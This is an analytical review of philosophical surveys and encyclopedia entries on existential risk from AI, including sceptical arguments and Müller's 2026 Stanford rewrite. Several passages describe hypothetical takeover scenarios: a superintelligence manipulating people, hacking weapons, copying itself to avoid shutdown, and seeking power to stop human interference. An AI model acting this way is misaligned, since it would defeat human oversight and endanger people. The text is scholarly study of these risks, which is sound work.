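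Classifying arguments by the mistake they make also assumes that they are mistaken. Whether the argument about time rests on an "illusion" depends on the evidence about timing, since it might be sensible to wait if superintelligence were three centuries away. Some of the replies would work whatever the sceptic said. On these replies, an AI system that resembles people is dangerous because people are dangerous, and one that doesn't is dangerous because it is hard to predict. Both claims may be true, but together they mean that no fact about how human-like AI is could count in the sceptics' favour.

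At one point the survey multiplies a tiny probability of superintelligence by an infinite loss and concludes that the mathematics counts against the sceptics. It concedes in a footnote that this may be a weak argument, like Pascal's Wager. The same argument would make any other remote chance of an infinite loss just as urgent.

### The distraction argument

One of the most popular objections is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru is also suspicious of the people giving the warnings, because some of them invest heavily in AI companies.

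Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
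3. So it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so they examine the premises. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of existential risk does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. AI companies do respond to present harms, at least when these threaten their brands. When Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline.

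Their evidence about politicians includes Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, instead cite the vetoed bill as a sign that fear of catastrophe is shaping American policy. Both may be right, since legislators spent time on the bill even though it did not become law.

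The reconstruction makes the first premise too easy to refute. It requires all four effects, while a critic needs only one that is large enough to distract people. Swoboda and colleagues partly make up for this by assessing the effects separately. They also admit that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data might help people today without making extinction less likely.

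The argument's conclusion is about the effects of discussing the risk, so even a sound version would not show that the risk is small. Someone could accept that conclusion and still think AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

Jecker and colleagues seem to accept this in their *Journal of Medical Ethics* paper *AI and the falling sky* (2024), which develops the worry more fully. They argue that headlines about existential risk divert attention from immediate problems, such as how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders lead public debates about ethics. But they end by recommending a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

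Jecker and colleagues list more neglected subjects than appear in the reconstruction, including existential risks that don't come from AI and possible benefits from AI on an existential scale. If worry about AI took money away from preventing pandemics, for instance, they could call that a distraction, but the reconstructed argument would not cover it because pandemics are not a harm caused by today's AI.

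### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All groups then rated different outcomes. If worry about extinction displaces other worries, participants who read about existential risks should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group.

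In the first experiment, the items about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings for immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

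So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about bias or job losses. But the main outcomes were ratings, and a participant can raise one rating without lowering another. Parliamentary committees and research funders do face a trade-off, because time or money spent on one problem is not available for the others. Reading five items once is also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage.

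Bareis and colleagues write that spending resources on one possible future "inevitably" redirects them from something else, whereas Swoboda and colleagues say attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Officials' time largely is zero-sum, though public worry may not be. Bareis and colleagues mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023. This shows that the subject reached powerful people, but to show that it distracted them, someone would have to find out what they would otherwise have worked on.

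### The argument from human frailty

Some critics think the trouble is less with AI than with the people who build and use it. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey blames many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty, where frailty includes ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and the failings of organisations:

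1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, we can minimise or mitigate the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So we can minimise or mitigate the risk in this way.
4. We already have other reasons to reduce those frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.
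6. So there is little need to spend significant resources on them.

They find the last step unconvincing because people may have to study the scenarios that, according to the argument, they should leave alone in order to know which frailties matter most. An engineer can't check for carelessness about deceptive AI without some idea of how an AI system might deceive people.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the first premise. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender could reply that combining them without enough care is itself a frailty. But if every bad outcome counts as frailty, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do.

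Finally, they doubt whether people can overcome their frailties well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, disagree so sharply about AI risk that at least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong. The second premise has a further problem, which is that reducing a necessary condition may not reduce the risk by much. Suppose 100 developers each have an independent 5% chance of making a disastrous mistake. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If training halved each developer's chance of a mistake, the chance would still be 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%.

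### The checkpoints argument

Other critics accept that a hostile superintelligence is conceivable but expect people to stop it in time. Pinker's advice about a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that AI was causing their extinction and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he was warning about existential risk himself. Swoboda and colleagues combine such remarks into the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

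1. Before a superintelligent AI system could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down when it becomes a threat.
3. People have an opportunity to intervene at every checkpoint.
4. So people are able to prevent an existential catastrophe.

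Like Vold and Harris's, this conclusion is only about what is possible, so it doesn't establish how likely a disaster is. People also gain little from an opportunity they don't notice.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and after a superintelligence exists. They consider the later ones almost worthless, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off.

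This reply is less successful against the version of the argument that Blake Richards and his co-authors make in the magazine *Noema*. They argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity, chips and data centres, and would therefore want to preserve us. Swoboda and colleagues answer that it could get resources without human help, for instance by trading shares. But a system that made a fortune this way would still have to pay people to mine metals, make chips and repair power stations. It might be able to direct the economy, but its skill at trading doesn't show that it could do without human workers.

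Swoboda and colleagues could reply that the system would need only some people, and only until machines replaced them. Companies already want to automate their work, and the system might help them. The fully automated economy would then be a checkpoint that people passed willingly, much as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. This reply is better, but it depends on people failing to see the danger for a long time, rather than on a superintelligence that can defeat any attempt to stop it.

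How much an AI system's need for human workers would protect us from existential risk depends on how that risk is defined. Swoboda and colleagues use the term mainly for extinction, and a system that needed human workers would have a strong reason not to kill them all. It would have no such reason to leave them free, so its need for workers would protect us much less under the broader definition, which includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

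They think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. Using it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and then to cooperate. AI models have sometimes developed new abilities unexpectedly, and researchers can misread what is happening inside them. On cooperation, Swoboda and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023. That is a reason for pessimism, but companies that ignored an open letter might respond differently to a serious accident.

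### What the case for concern takes for granted

Bareis and colleagues examine the other side in an integrative narrative review, which interprets a varied body of writing instead of combining numerical results. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for works about AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts. They excluded another 29 on closer reading, and at least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81.

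They looked for assumptions that make an AI catastrophe sound plausible but that the papers rarely defend:

- **Competition:** AI progress is a contest between humans and machines, and success in games or on tests shows general ability.
- **Minds:** more computing power will eventually produce consciousness or a will of its own.
- **Calculation:** researchers can work out the date or probability of events with no precedent.
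- **Suddenness:** AI may escape control so abruptly that there is only a short time left to act.
- **Independence:** AI will keep improving by itself, whatever happens to chip supplies, investment, politics or the companies that own it.

The criticism about independence is the most useful, because anyone who predicts a takeover should be able to explain where the electricity will come from. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the economic and physical conditions that AI development depends on, and they treat Thorstad's paper on the singularity as one of the few exceptions. But Carlsmith considers such obstacles, including the cost of chip factories, and Kulveit and colleagues' account, which appeared after the review's search, is mainly about economic and political institutions.

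The assumption that machines will become conscious matters less, because neither Vold and Harris's argument nor the ones that Bales and colleagues survey depend on it. Papers that do expect machines to become conscious should defend the idea.

Bareis and colleagues warn that calculated figures give speculation an "aura" of objectivity. One of their examples is a paper by Turchin that puts the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5%. Their warning is a good reason to ask how an author arrived at a number, but the impression a number makes on readers does not show whether the number is too high.

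They turn these points into a list of questions for readers, such as whether a paper switches from AI to artificial general intelligence without defining the latter. They conclude that the predicted catastrophes are "wishful worries", a phrase they take from D. C. Brock, rather than plausible developments that policymakers must treat as a priority. The phrase does not fit extinction well, because Brock used it for problems that it would be nice to have.

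The conclusion is also stronger than the review can support. A claim can be plausible even if many papers argue for it poorly, since there may be better arguments elsewhere. A search of academic databases is likely to miss many books and online reports, which Bareis and colleagues say dominate this debate. They also describe how common each assumption is with phrases like "many papers" and "a considerable proportion". Without counts, a reader can't tell whether an assumption is typical of the 81 papers or only of the more eccentric ones.

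### How fairly the reviews treat their opponents

Swoboda and colleagues are the fairest of the three. They state premises that a critic could defend, and they find something true in each argument. But they say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy", so a reader can't assume that Gebru or Pinker would accept the versions they refute. They took the distraction argument mostly from journalism and a blog post by Thorstad, and their preprint does not cite Jecker and colleagues' more careful version, published nine months earlier. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the open letter they discuss.

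Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the critics at length, but they promise at the outset to expose the "many shortcomings" of sceptical arguments and to reveal the critics' motives. Their category for arguments from authority also covers personal attacks. There they quote, without objecting, a passage that explains the computer scientist Peter Bentley's scepticism by saying that he is "simply offended".

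Bareis and colleagues are more systematic, and they have published their full list of papers so that others can check their reading. They describe the people who worry about AI less carefully. They define longtermism as the view that possible future people's lives are more valuable than those of people alive now, but longtermists usually claim only that future lives matter as much as present ones, and that there could be a great many of them. Bareis and colleagues also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose political ties helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, although he had publicly dismissed the idea that AI would kill humanity.

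One of their questions for readers is whether an author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. It is a good question, but readers should also ask about sceptics' interests. Nick Clegg, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote as a critic of speculative fears, was an executive at Meta, a company that would benefit from lighter regulation.

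## The encyclopedia entries of 2020 and 2021, and the Stanford rewrite of 2026

Müller has twice explained the arguments about catastrophic risk in an encyclopedia entry on the ethics of AI. Such an entry also has to cover privacy, bias and employment, which leaves only a few paragraphs for these arguments, whereas the reviews of sceptical arguments are entirely about catastrophic risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy published his first version on 30 April 2020. Its list of changes, *New in this Archive*, dates the rewrite to 27 March 2026 and records changes to both the main text and the bibliography. A later list, *What's New*, shows no further revision from 11 August 2026 onwards. The new text replaced the old one at the same web address, but the 2020 version is still available in the archived Winter 2023 edition.

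### The singularity in 2020

In 2020, Müller thought an article like his should "analyse the issues" and "deflate the non-issues". He put the singularity last of his ten topics and divided it into superintelligence, existential risk and control.

He gives the familiar version of the argument, in which AI systems reach the human level and then build better ones. The singularity is the point after which AI development is out of human control and hard to predict.

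Müller describes two versions of this argument. Ray Kurzweil's version extends a trend in computing power. In 1999, he predicted that supercomputers would match the human brain's capacity by 2010, that people would be able to upload their minds by 2030, and that the singularity would come by 2045. The other, which Müller credits to Chalmers, is about intelligence instead of computing power. Müller sees "obvious weaknesses" in treating the two as the same, but he agrees with Kurzweil that people underestimate exponential growth. He cites an estimate that the computing power used to train a single AI system grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, when doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

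He also tests readers by asking how far they would get in 30 steps if the first step were one metre long and each step were twice as long as the one before. His answer, the Moon, is an underestimate. You would pass the Moon on the 29th step and finish more than a million kilometres away, nearly three times as far.

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous assumes that a superintelligence would not automatically be benevolent. Müller contrasts this assumption with a tradition in ethics, going back to Kant, which holds that more rational beings understand morality better and are better at acting on it. His main objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, so that for any two intelligent agents, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. Müller complains that neither discusses intelligence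 at any length in his books.

The assumption does look doubtful. Suppose Anna scores 9 for science and 3 for persuasion, while Ben scores 4 and 8. Neither is more intelligent overall unless we decide how much each ability counts. This objection is more basic than the one Bales and colleagues raised four years later, because they doubted that we can multiply amounts of intelligence but allowed that we might be able to rank them.

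However, the objection doesn't rule out superintelligence. A machine that scores 20 for both science and persuasion beats Anna and Ben no matter how we weigh the two abilities, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only a machine like this. The objection is more of a problem for the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is supposed to be more intelligent than the last. If a new system is better than its designer at writing code but worse at having original ideas, there may be no single quantity that keeps growing.

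Müller also asks whether the singularity is just a "myth", as Floridi and the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia have argued. He observes that people who work on AI often assume it is. He suggests this may be because they fear bad publicity, overestimate the practical difficulties, or have good reasons, but he doesn't choose between these explanations.

In his brief section on existential risk, he says that superintelligent systems might decide to end human existence because it conflicts with their preferences, or might end it because they don't care. He doesn't explain why such preferences would be likely. He mentions Bostrom's paperclip machine only in the section on control, as a modern version of the King Midas story, in which the designers get what they asked for and regret it. He doesn't use the term "instrumental convergence" or present the idea that a machine would gather resources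 whatever its goal was. A reader therefore couldn't learn from this version why so many writers expected superintelligence to be dangerous.

Müller instead discusses the "great filter", a hypothetical obstacle that prevents nearly all intelligent species from spreading through space. If every intelligent species eventually invents AI and is destroyed by it, that might help explain why we see no sign of life elsewhere. But a machine that destroyed its makers to get resources would presumably go on collecting more, so we might expect to see the machines even if their makers were gone.

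### The Internet Encyclopedia's passage

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Gordon and Nyholm wrote a year later, sorts the main issues by date:

| Period | Issues |
|---|---|
| Early 21st century | Autonomous vehicles and weapons, bias in law, privacy, and decisions nobody can explain |
| 2040s to 2100 | Governing AI, the moral and legal status of machines, human-machine interaction, mass automation |
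| From the 2100s | The singularity, mass unemployment, space colonisation |

They give no reason for putting the singularity in the 2100s, a surprising choice even in 2021. Chalmers, whose article they cite, thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100 and expected superintelligence within decades after that. A reader who trusted their timetable would conclude that the danger only affected people not yet born.

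This doesn't fit well with what Gordon and Nyholm write elsewhere in the entry. They report the suggestion that humanity's survival may depend on giving AI systems solid moral standards, and they list preventing existential risks among the reasons for building ethics into machines. If that is right, the work has to be finished before the machines become powerful.

The entries describe the danger as intelligent machines that might "turn against their creators". The phrase suggests rebellion, the Hollywood scenario that Vold and Harris, and Bales and colleagues, carefully reject.

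They discuss the singularity itself under the heading "Singularity and Value Alignment" and begin by admitting that some writers think the topic belongs to science fiction. They quote I. J. Good's line about the last invention people need ever make, but leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how people can control it. Müller's 2026 version includes the condition. Without it, Good sounds like a pure optimist, and readers miss that he had already raised the problem of control in 1965.

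Gordon and Nyholm then report that many people find an intelligence explosion inconceivable, while others take it so seriously that they fear extinction. Among the worried, they name the philosophers Bostrom and Toby Ord, as well as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. These names show that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy did not treat the subject as a fringe concern. But readers can't test a list of worried people the way they can test the numbered premises of Vold and Harris's argument.

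### What Müller changed in 2026

The rewritten section is called "Superintelligence & Existential Risk". It is built around the two-step story in which AI first escapes human control and then, with significant probability, does enormous harm. The main changes are these:

| Subject | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the entry | Last of ten topics | Eighth of ten, before politics and policy |
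| The paperclip machine | A case of getting what you asked for | A case of instrumental convergence |
| Orthogonality | Rationality and morality are "entirely independent" | Bostrom's own, weaker wording, with arguments on both sides |
| Intelligence as one-dimensional | The main objection | Gone |
| The great filter | Discussed | Gone |
| Control | A separate part | One paragraph, mostly on giving machines the right values |
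| Survival stories | Absent | Mentioned |
| Fanaticism | Absent | "Often" part of the discussion |

Instrumental convergence is the most important addition because it fills the gap in the earlier version. Müller illustrates it with the paperclip machine and a program told to play good chess, but he moves very quickly from acquiring resources to extinction. Many companies acquire resources without causing extinction, and Müller doesn't give the reason Thorstad demands for thinking that a machine would keep acquiring them until people lost everything.

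The treatment of orthogonality is more balanced than before. Müller mentions the objection he made with Cannon, that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, and then a defence of the thesis by the philosopher Leonard Dung. His account of the objection has changed slightly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attributes the two senses to combining orthogonality with instrumental convergence, whereas in the original paper he and Cannon attributed them to combining orthogonality with the claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape control.

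Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call accounts of how humanity avoids destruction by AI "survival stories." Müller reports their view that people who dismiss the danger rely on stories just as speculative as the disaster scenarios they reject. The point is fair to both sides, and it was missing from the 2020 entry, where only the worried side had to defend its assumptions. He adds Kasirzadeh's distinction between abrupt and gradual catastrophes, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument that misuse as well as misalignment could threaten our existence.

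The tone has changed as well. In 2020 Müller described the participants as technophiles who expect "broadly welcome changes". In 2026 he describes the changes they expect as "broadly radical" and notes that avoiding existential risk has become a common theme at the major AI companies. In his section on employment, he writes that predictions about AI have a long history of exaggeration, but that most in the past five years turned out to be underestimates. In the list of slogans at the end of the entry, the one he attributes to Bostrom has changed from "AI may kill us all" to "AI may well kill us all".

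Müller doesn't explain why he removed his objection about the dimensions of intelligence. He may have decided it was weaker than he had thought, or needed the space. He still points readers to papers on whether current AI is heading for a singularity, including Thorstad's, but he no longer gives them an objection to think through themselves. The new version explains the case for concern better than the old one did, but it doesn't explain the case against an intelligence explosion as well.

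He also thinks the "battle lines" in the debate about extinction have hardened, while work on instrumental convergence and on AI risk in general has seen more movement. He says some of the discussion of long-term risk is now moving away from extinction and superintelligence altogether.

### Three years or three thousand

Müller calls long-term thinking "the crucial feature of this literature". In 2020 he wrote that it did not really matter whether the singularity, or some other catastrophe, came in 30, 300 or 3,000 years. In 2026 he changed the figures to 3, 30 and 3,000. He cites an article by Seth Baum and colleagues on the long-term trajectories of human civilisation for support.

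This is nearly true if every future year counts equally and humanity would otherwise last another million years. Extinction in three years would then eliminate 999,997 years of human history, and extinction in 3,000 years would eliminate 997,000, only about 0.3% fewer.

But the date matters much more for almost everything else. Extinction in three years would kill more than eight billion people alive today, while extinction in 3,000 years would kill none of them. Someone who cares only about their children and grandchildren has a strong reason to worry about the earlier date and hardly any reason to worry about the later one. The date also affects how much of the same total risk people alive today face. We would all face a 10% risk if it were concentrated in the next three years. If it were spread evenly over 3,000 years, the risk in the next fifty would be less than 0.2%.

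The date also affects what people should do. If dangerous systems were three years away, they would probably resemble today's systems, and there would be no time to train a new generation of researchers or negotiate a treaty slowly. If they were 3,000 years away, research on today's systems might be useless, a point Thorstad has made about much shorter delays.

Müller's claim about 3,000 years may only describe how other people think. It fits some writing about the very distant future, but not most of the recent arguments. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, later more than 10%, is for a catastrophe by 2070, and it would be lower if he gave AI developers less time to build the systems he is worried about. Cunningham and his fellow economists are trying to measure whether AI is already speeding up its own development. A few sentences before the claim about 3,000 years, Müller writes that the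 argument seems to involve the view that technical development is close to AGI. If it does, the date is relevant to the argument.

Müller (2025) takes a more moderate position in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics*, a chapter on how to divide effort between visible problems and distant ones. He calls the choice a false dilemma, because any rational agent will consider both short-term and long-term consequences, along with other factors. That seems right, but such an agent still has to decide what to do first, and knowing which problem is coming sooner helps with that decision.

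The 2026 section opens by citing another attempt to reconcile the two sides, *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023). In it, Sætra and Danaher recommend separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. They warn that without a proper discussion, people could end up managing neither short-term nor long-term risks. The label "long-term" may be part of the problem, because it groups a catastrophe that some people expect within a decade with one in the year 5000, and contrasts both with problems that are supposed to be urgent.

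### Fanaticism

The other claim worth testing is that the discussion of existential risk is "often wedded" to fanaticism. Müller uses the word in a technical sense, for the view that a very large long-run benefit, even at a low probability, outweighs a medium-sized benefit that we can securely foresee.

In its strict form, the view applies to every probability above zero, however small. It follows from two assumptions: that we should choose whatever has the highest expected value, and that there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. If *v* is the value of the safe option and *p* is the probability that the gamble pays off, the gamble is better whenever its prize, *V*, is large enough:

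*pV* > *v* whenever *V* > *v* ÷ *p*

For example, suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving ten thousand trillion people who would otherwise never live. The gamble saves 10,000 people on average, so a fanatic takes it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Most people find this absurd.

It is hard to say what has gone wrong, though. One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but this could mean ignoring the risk from a factory that exposes each of 100 million people to a one in ten million chance of death, even though it will probably kill about ten of them. Another is to limit how valuable any outcome can be, but then saving more people eventually counts for almost nothing. Philosophers still disagree about whether fanaticism is acceptable, and Müller cites several of their recent papers.

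Some writers on AI risk reason this way. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue from a tiny probability of an infinite loss, which is extremely fanatical, although they concede that the argument might be weak. Anyone who thinks the risk is one in a billion but still wants to put it ahead of malaria because of all the people who might live in the future has the same problem.

But many people who worry about AI don't think the probability of disaster is low. Carlsmith first estimated a one in twenty chance of disaster within fifty years. That is far higher than the chance that a particular house will burn down in any one year, and nobody calls it fanatical to insure a house. Müller also cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They may be badly wrong, but their mistake would be in estimating the probability, not in letting a remote possibility outweigh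 everything else.

These writers don't need to count future generations either. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades is an expected loss of about 80 million people alive today. A government could make that a priority on ordinary public safety grounds, without deciding whether people in the distant future matter as much as we do.

A person deciding what to do may still face small probabilities. Even if the total risk is 5%, the chance that a single researcher's career makes the difference between survival and catastrophe might be one in a hundred million. Someone who chooses that career over a reliable way of helping others is taking a gamble that will almost certainly fail. A vote in a national election is also very unlikely to decide the result, though people vote for other reasons too. Müller has therefore identified a real issue, but it mainly concerns individual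 choices and people who think the risk is remote, not everyone who takes the risk seriously.

Müller adds that being too cautious has downsides, as does being too reckless. For example, slowing AI down could delay new medicines. His point holds whether or not anybody is a fanatic.

### Why Müller thinks the discussion is worth having

Müller justifies the discussion to skeptical readers in both versions, at the end of the part on superintelligence in 2020 and at the end of the whole section in 2026. In 2020 he wrote that even people with compelling reasons against a singularity face a "significant possibility" of being wrong, since philosophy is not an established science. Discussing such a "very high-impact risk" was therefore justified even for someone who thought it very unlikely. In 2026 he writes more simply that philosophers who reject the arguments should acknowledge that they might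 be wrong, so the discussion "can be justified and fruitful".

The newer version leaves out the reference to high impact, on which much of the argument relied. The possibility of being wrong isn't enough to justify a research programme, since we might be wrong about almost anything, including astrology. AI is different because a mistake about it could do enormous harm, while discussing it takes little effort. This defence isn't fanatical, because it recommends a small precaution and doesn't claim that the risk outweighs everything else.

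Müller could have drawn a stronger conclusion from the possibility of error. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. She is 90% sure the argument is sound, and would put the chance at 20% if it weren't. Her overall estimate should then be (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 20%), or about 2.1%, which is more than twenty times her argument's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. She can't admit a significant chance of error and also keep her probability very low, unless she thinks catastrophe would be very unlikely even if her argument failed.

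### The handbooks of 2025 and 2026

The rewritten entry lists several new handbooks and collections. One of them, *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and John Zerilli, contains the chapter in which Müller rejects the choice between short-term and long-term ethics. The chapter is relevant to catastrophic risk, but it discusses how much attention to give distant problems rather than testing an argument premise by premise, as Vold and Harris do. The entry's bibliography lists the chapter under "Müller and Bostrom", but Müller's university lists him as the only author.

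Müller also wrote chapters for two of the other books. His chapter in *A Companion to Applied Philosophy of AI* (2025), edited by Martin Hähnel and Regina Müller, is about opacity, the difficulty of knowing how an AI system reaches its results. His chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), edited by Nathalie Smuha, is an overview of the philosophy of AI. He cites this overview on whether current AI is on course for a singularity. The bibliography also lists Floridi and Taddeo's *A Companion to Digital Ethics* (2025), but he cites none of its chapters in the section on existential risk.

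In that section of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, every chapter Müller cites from a handbook or collection published since 2024 is his own, including one on human enhancement with a co-author. He cites many journal articles by other people, but a reader who follows his references to handbooks will mostly find his own work.

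## Which arguments the surveys rank highest, and how later authors use them

The three main surveys all appear to rank the same basic argument highest, in which a very capable AI system escapes control and has goals that conflict with ours. None of them ranks the arguments explicitly, so this is an inference from which argument comes first, how much space it gets and what the authors conclude about it. The surveys differ on how capable the system has to be and on what else deserves attention.

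| | Vold and Harris | Bales and colleagues | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead argument | The control problem | Power-seeking | AI surpasses human intelligence, escapes control and may then destroy us |
| Is superintelligence required? | No, a narrow system might be enough if it ran something critical | No, large numbers or a voluntary handover of power might be enough | Yes, in the classic version |
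| Is an intelligence explosion required? | No, it is one route among several | No, but it would make very capable systems more likely | Not strictly, since there are other routes to superintelligence |
| Competition | A separate source of risk | A reason why people might deploy dangerous systems | Not discussed in the section on existential risk |
| Misuse | A separate source of risk, mostly indirect | Set aside, though it may be just as serious | One sentence |
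| Verdict | "(Very) low probability", for the control problem | Plausible, with the main disputes unresolved | Worth discussing, even for people who think the probability is very low |

The case for catastrophic AI risk no longer depends on an intelligence explosion, which was central to the debate in 2008 and 2012. Bales and colleagues offer it as just "one reason" to expect dangerously capable systems. All three surveys rely more on instrumental convergence. Vold and Harris need it for their fourth premise, and it is Bales and colleagues' usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power. Müller needs it to explain how a harmless-sounding goal like making paperclips could lead to extinction.

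Vold and Harris also hint at a different ranking when they describe the arguments about AI races as "more immediate, and practically grounded" than the earlier ones about hypothetical advanced systems. They gave the control problem the most space because it is new, so the later parts of their chapter are a better guide to which dangers they find most realistic.

### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the three verdicts comes from differences in scope. Vold and Harris write mostly about extinction, while Bales and colleagues include threats to human autonomy and any globally devastating harm. Müller judges whether the discussion is worth having, not how large the risk is.

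One person could therefore accept all three. Suppose she thinks there is a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and a 0.5% chance that AI causes extinction. She could call the risk of extinction very low, call a catastrophe plausible, and think that philosophers should discuss both.

The descriptions "plausible" and "very low" also overlap. Bales and colleagues describe three camps: pessimists who expect extinction by default, people who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and people who doubt that the risk is even that significant. Their example of the middle camp is Carlsmith, whose estimate was above 10%. Vold and Harris would fit there too, though they would probably give a much lower estimate.

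The dates of these works also matter. Vold and Harris, whose preprint is dated 2021, noted that many scholars thought general AI was a long way off. Bales and colleagues begin by saying that AI "has arrived", and cite a large 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. Vold and Harris might reach a different verdict if they revised their chapter today, even with the same philosophical views.

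Some disagreements, such as the one over how much to learn from training failures, would remain even if everyone answered the same question in the same year. Vold and Harris doubt that failures like the robot vacuum cleaner's are evidence about far more intelligent systems. Bales and colleagues use similar cases, the boat race and the shield collector, to argue that developers may find dangerous behaviour hard to foresee.

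Vold and Harris think an AI system would need something like consciousness to attack people deliberately, but Bales and colleagues think a system could disempower people without it, just to stop them from interfering with its goals. If Bales and colleagues are right, Vold and Harris leave out one of the main routes to catastrophe when they call the risk very low.

### What the later citations do

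Later authors sometimes cite a survey as if it were simply an argument for the danger. Bales and colleagues list Vold and Harris with Bostrom and Ord among the philosophers and others who fear that AI could be catastrophic, without mentioning the "very low" probability. Thorstad similarly lists the survey by Bales and colleagues among academic papers that defend concerns about existential risk, although they aimed only at plausibility and reported objections throughout.

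Thorstad's second citation, in a footnote, matters more to his argument. He quotes their definition of instrumental convergence as an example of the claim he finds too weak, that certain subgoals would be useful. He gives two other examples, one from Leonard Dung and one from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Bales co-wrote two of the three definitions, so the footnote is weaker evidence than it looks of how the field defines the thesis. For the argument as a whole, Thorstad uses Carlsmith's six premises rather than a version from either survey.

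Tarsney cites the *Philosophy Compass* survey in three footnotes, and his theorems don't depend on any of them. In the first, he recommends it as a recent survey. In the other two, he cites it, along with several other works, to show that many researchers expect alignment to be very difficult and that power-seeking is central to recent worries.

In the Stanford entry's section on existential risk, Müller cites the fourth page of the survey, together with Gallow's paper, for the meaning of "instrumental convergence". He doesn't mention that Gallow doubts part of the thesis. The survey covers that doubt, along with several other objections that Müller had no room for. He doesn't cite Vold and Harris in this section.

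*Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, was probably not influenced by the *Philosophy Compass* survey. It cites work by all of the survey's three authors: a paper by Bales on whether AI systems will maximise expected utility, one by D'Alessandro on which moral theory to align them with, and one that Kirk-Giannini wrote with Simon Goldstein. But it doesn't cite the survey. The agenda has no date, but the newest published works it discusses are from 2023, so it was probably finished before the survey came out.

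The Global Priorities Institute's agenda is still a useful comparison because it divides the subject differently. The institute lists dictatorship enabled by AI alongside extinction and disempowerment, and asks whether accidents or misuse should be the more urgent concern, a question Bales and colleagues set aside. It also asks for careful work on the arguments both for and against these risks.

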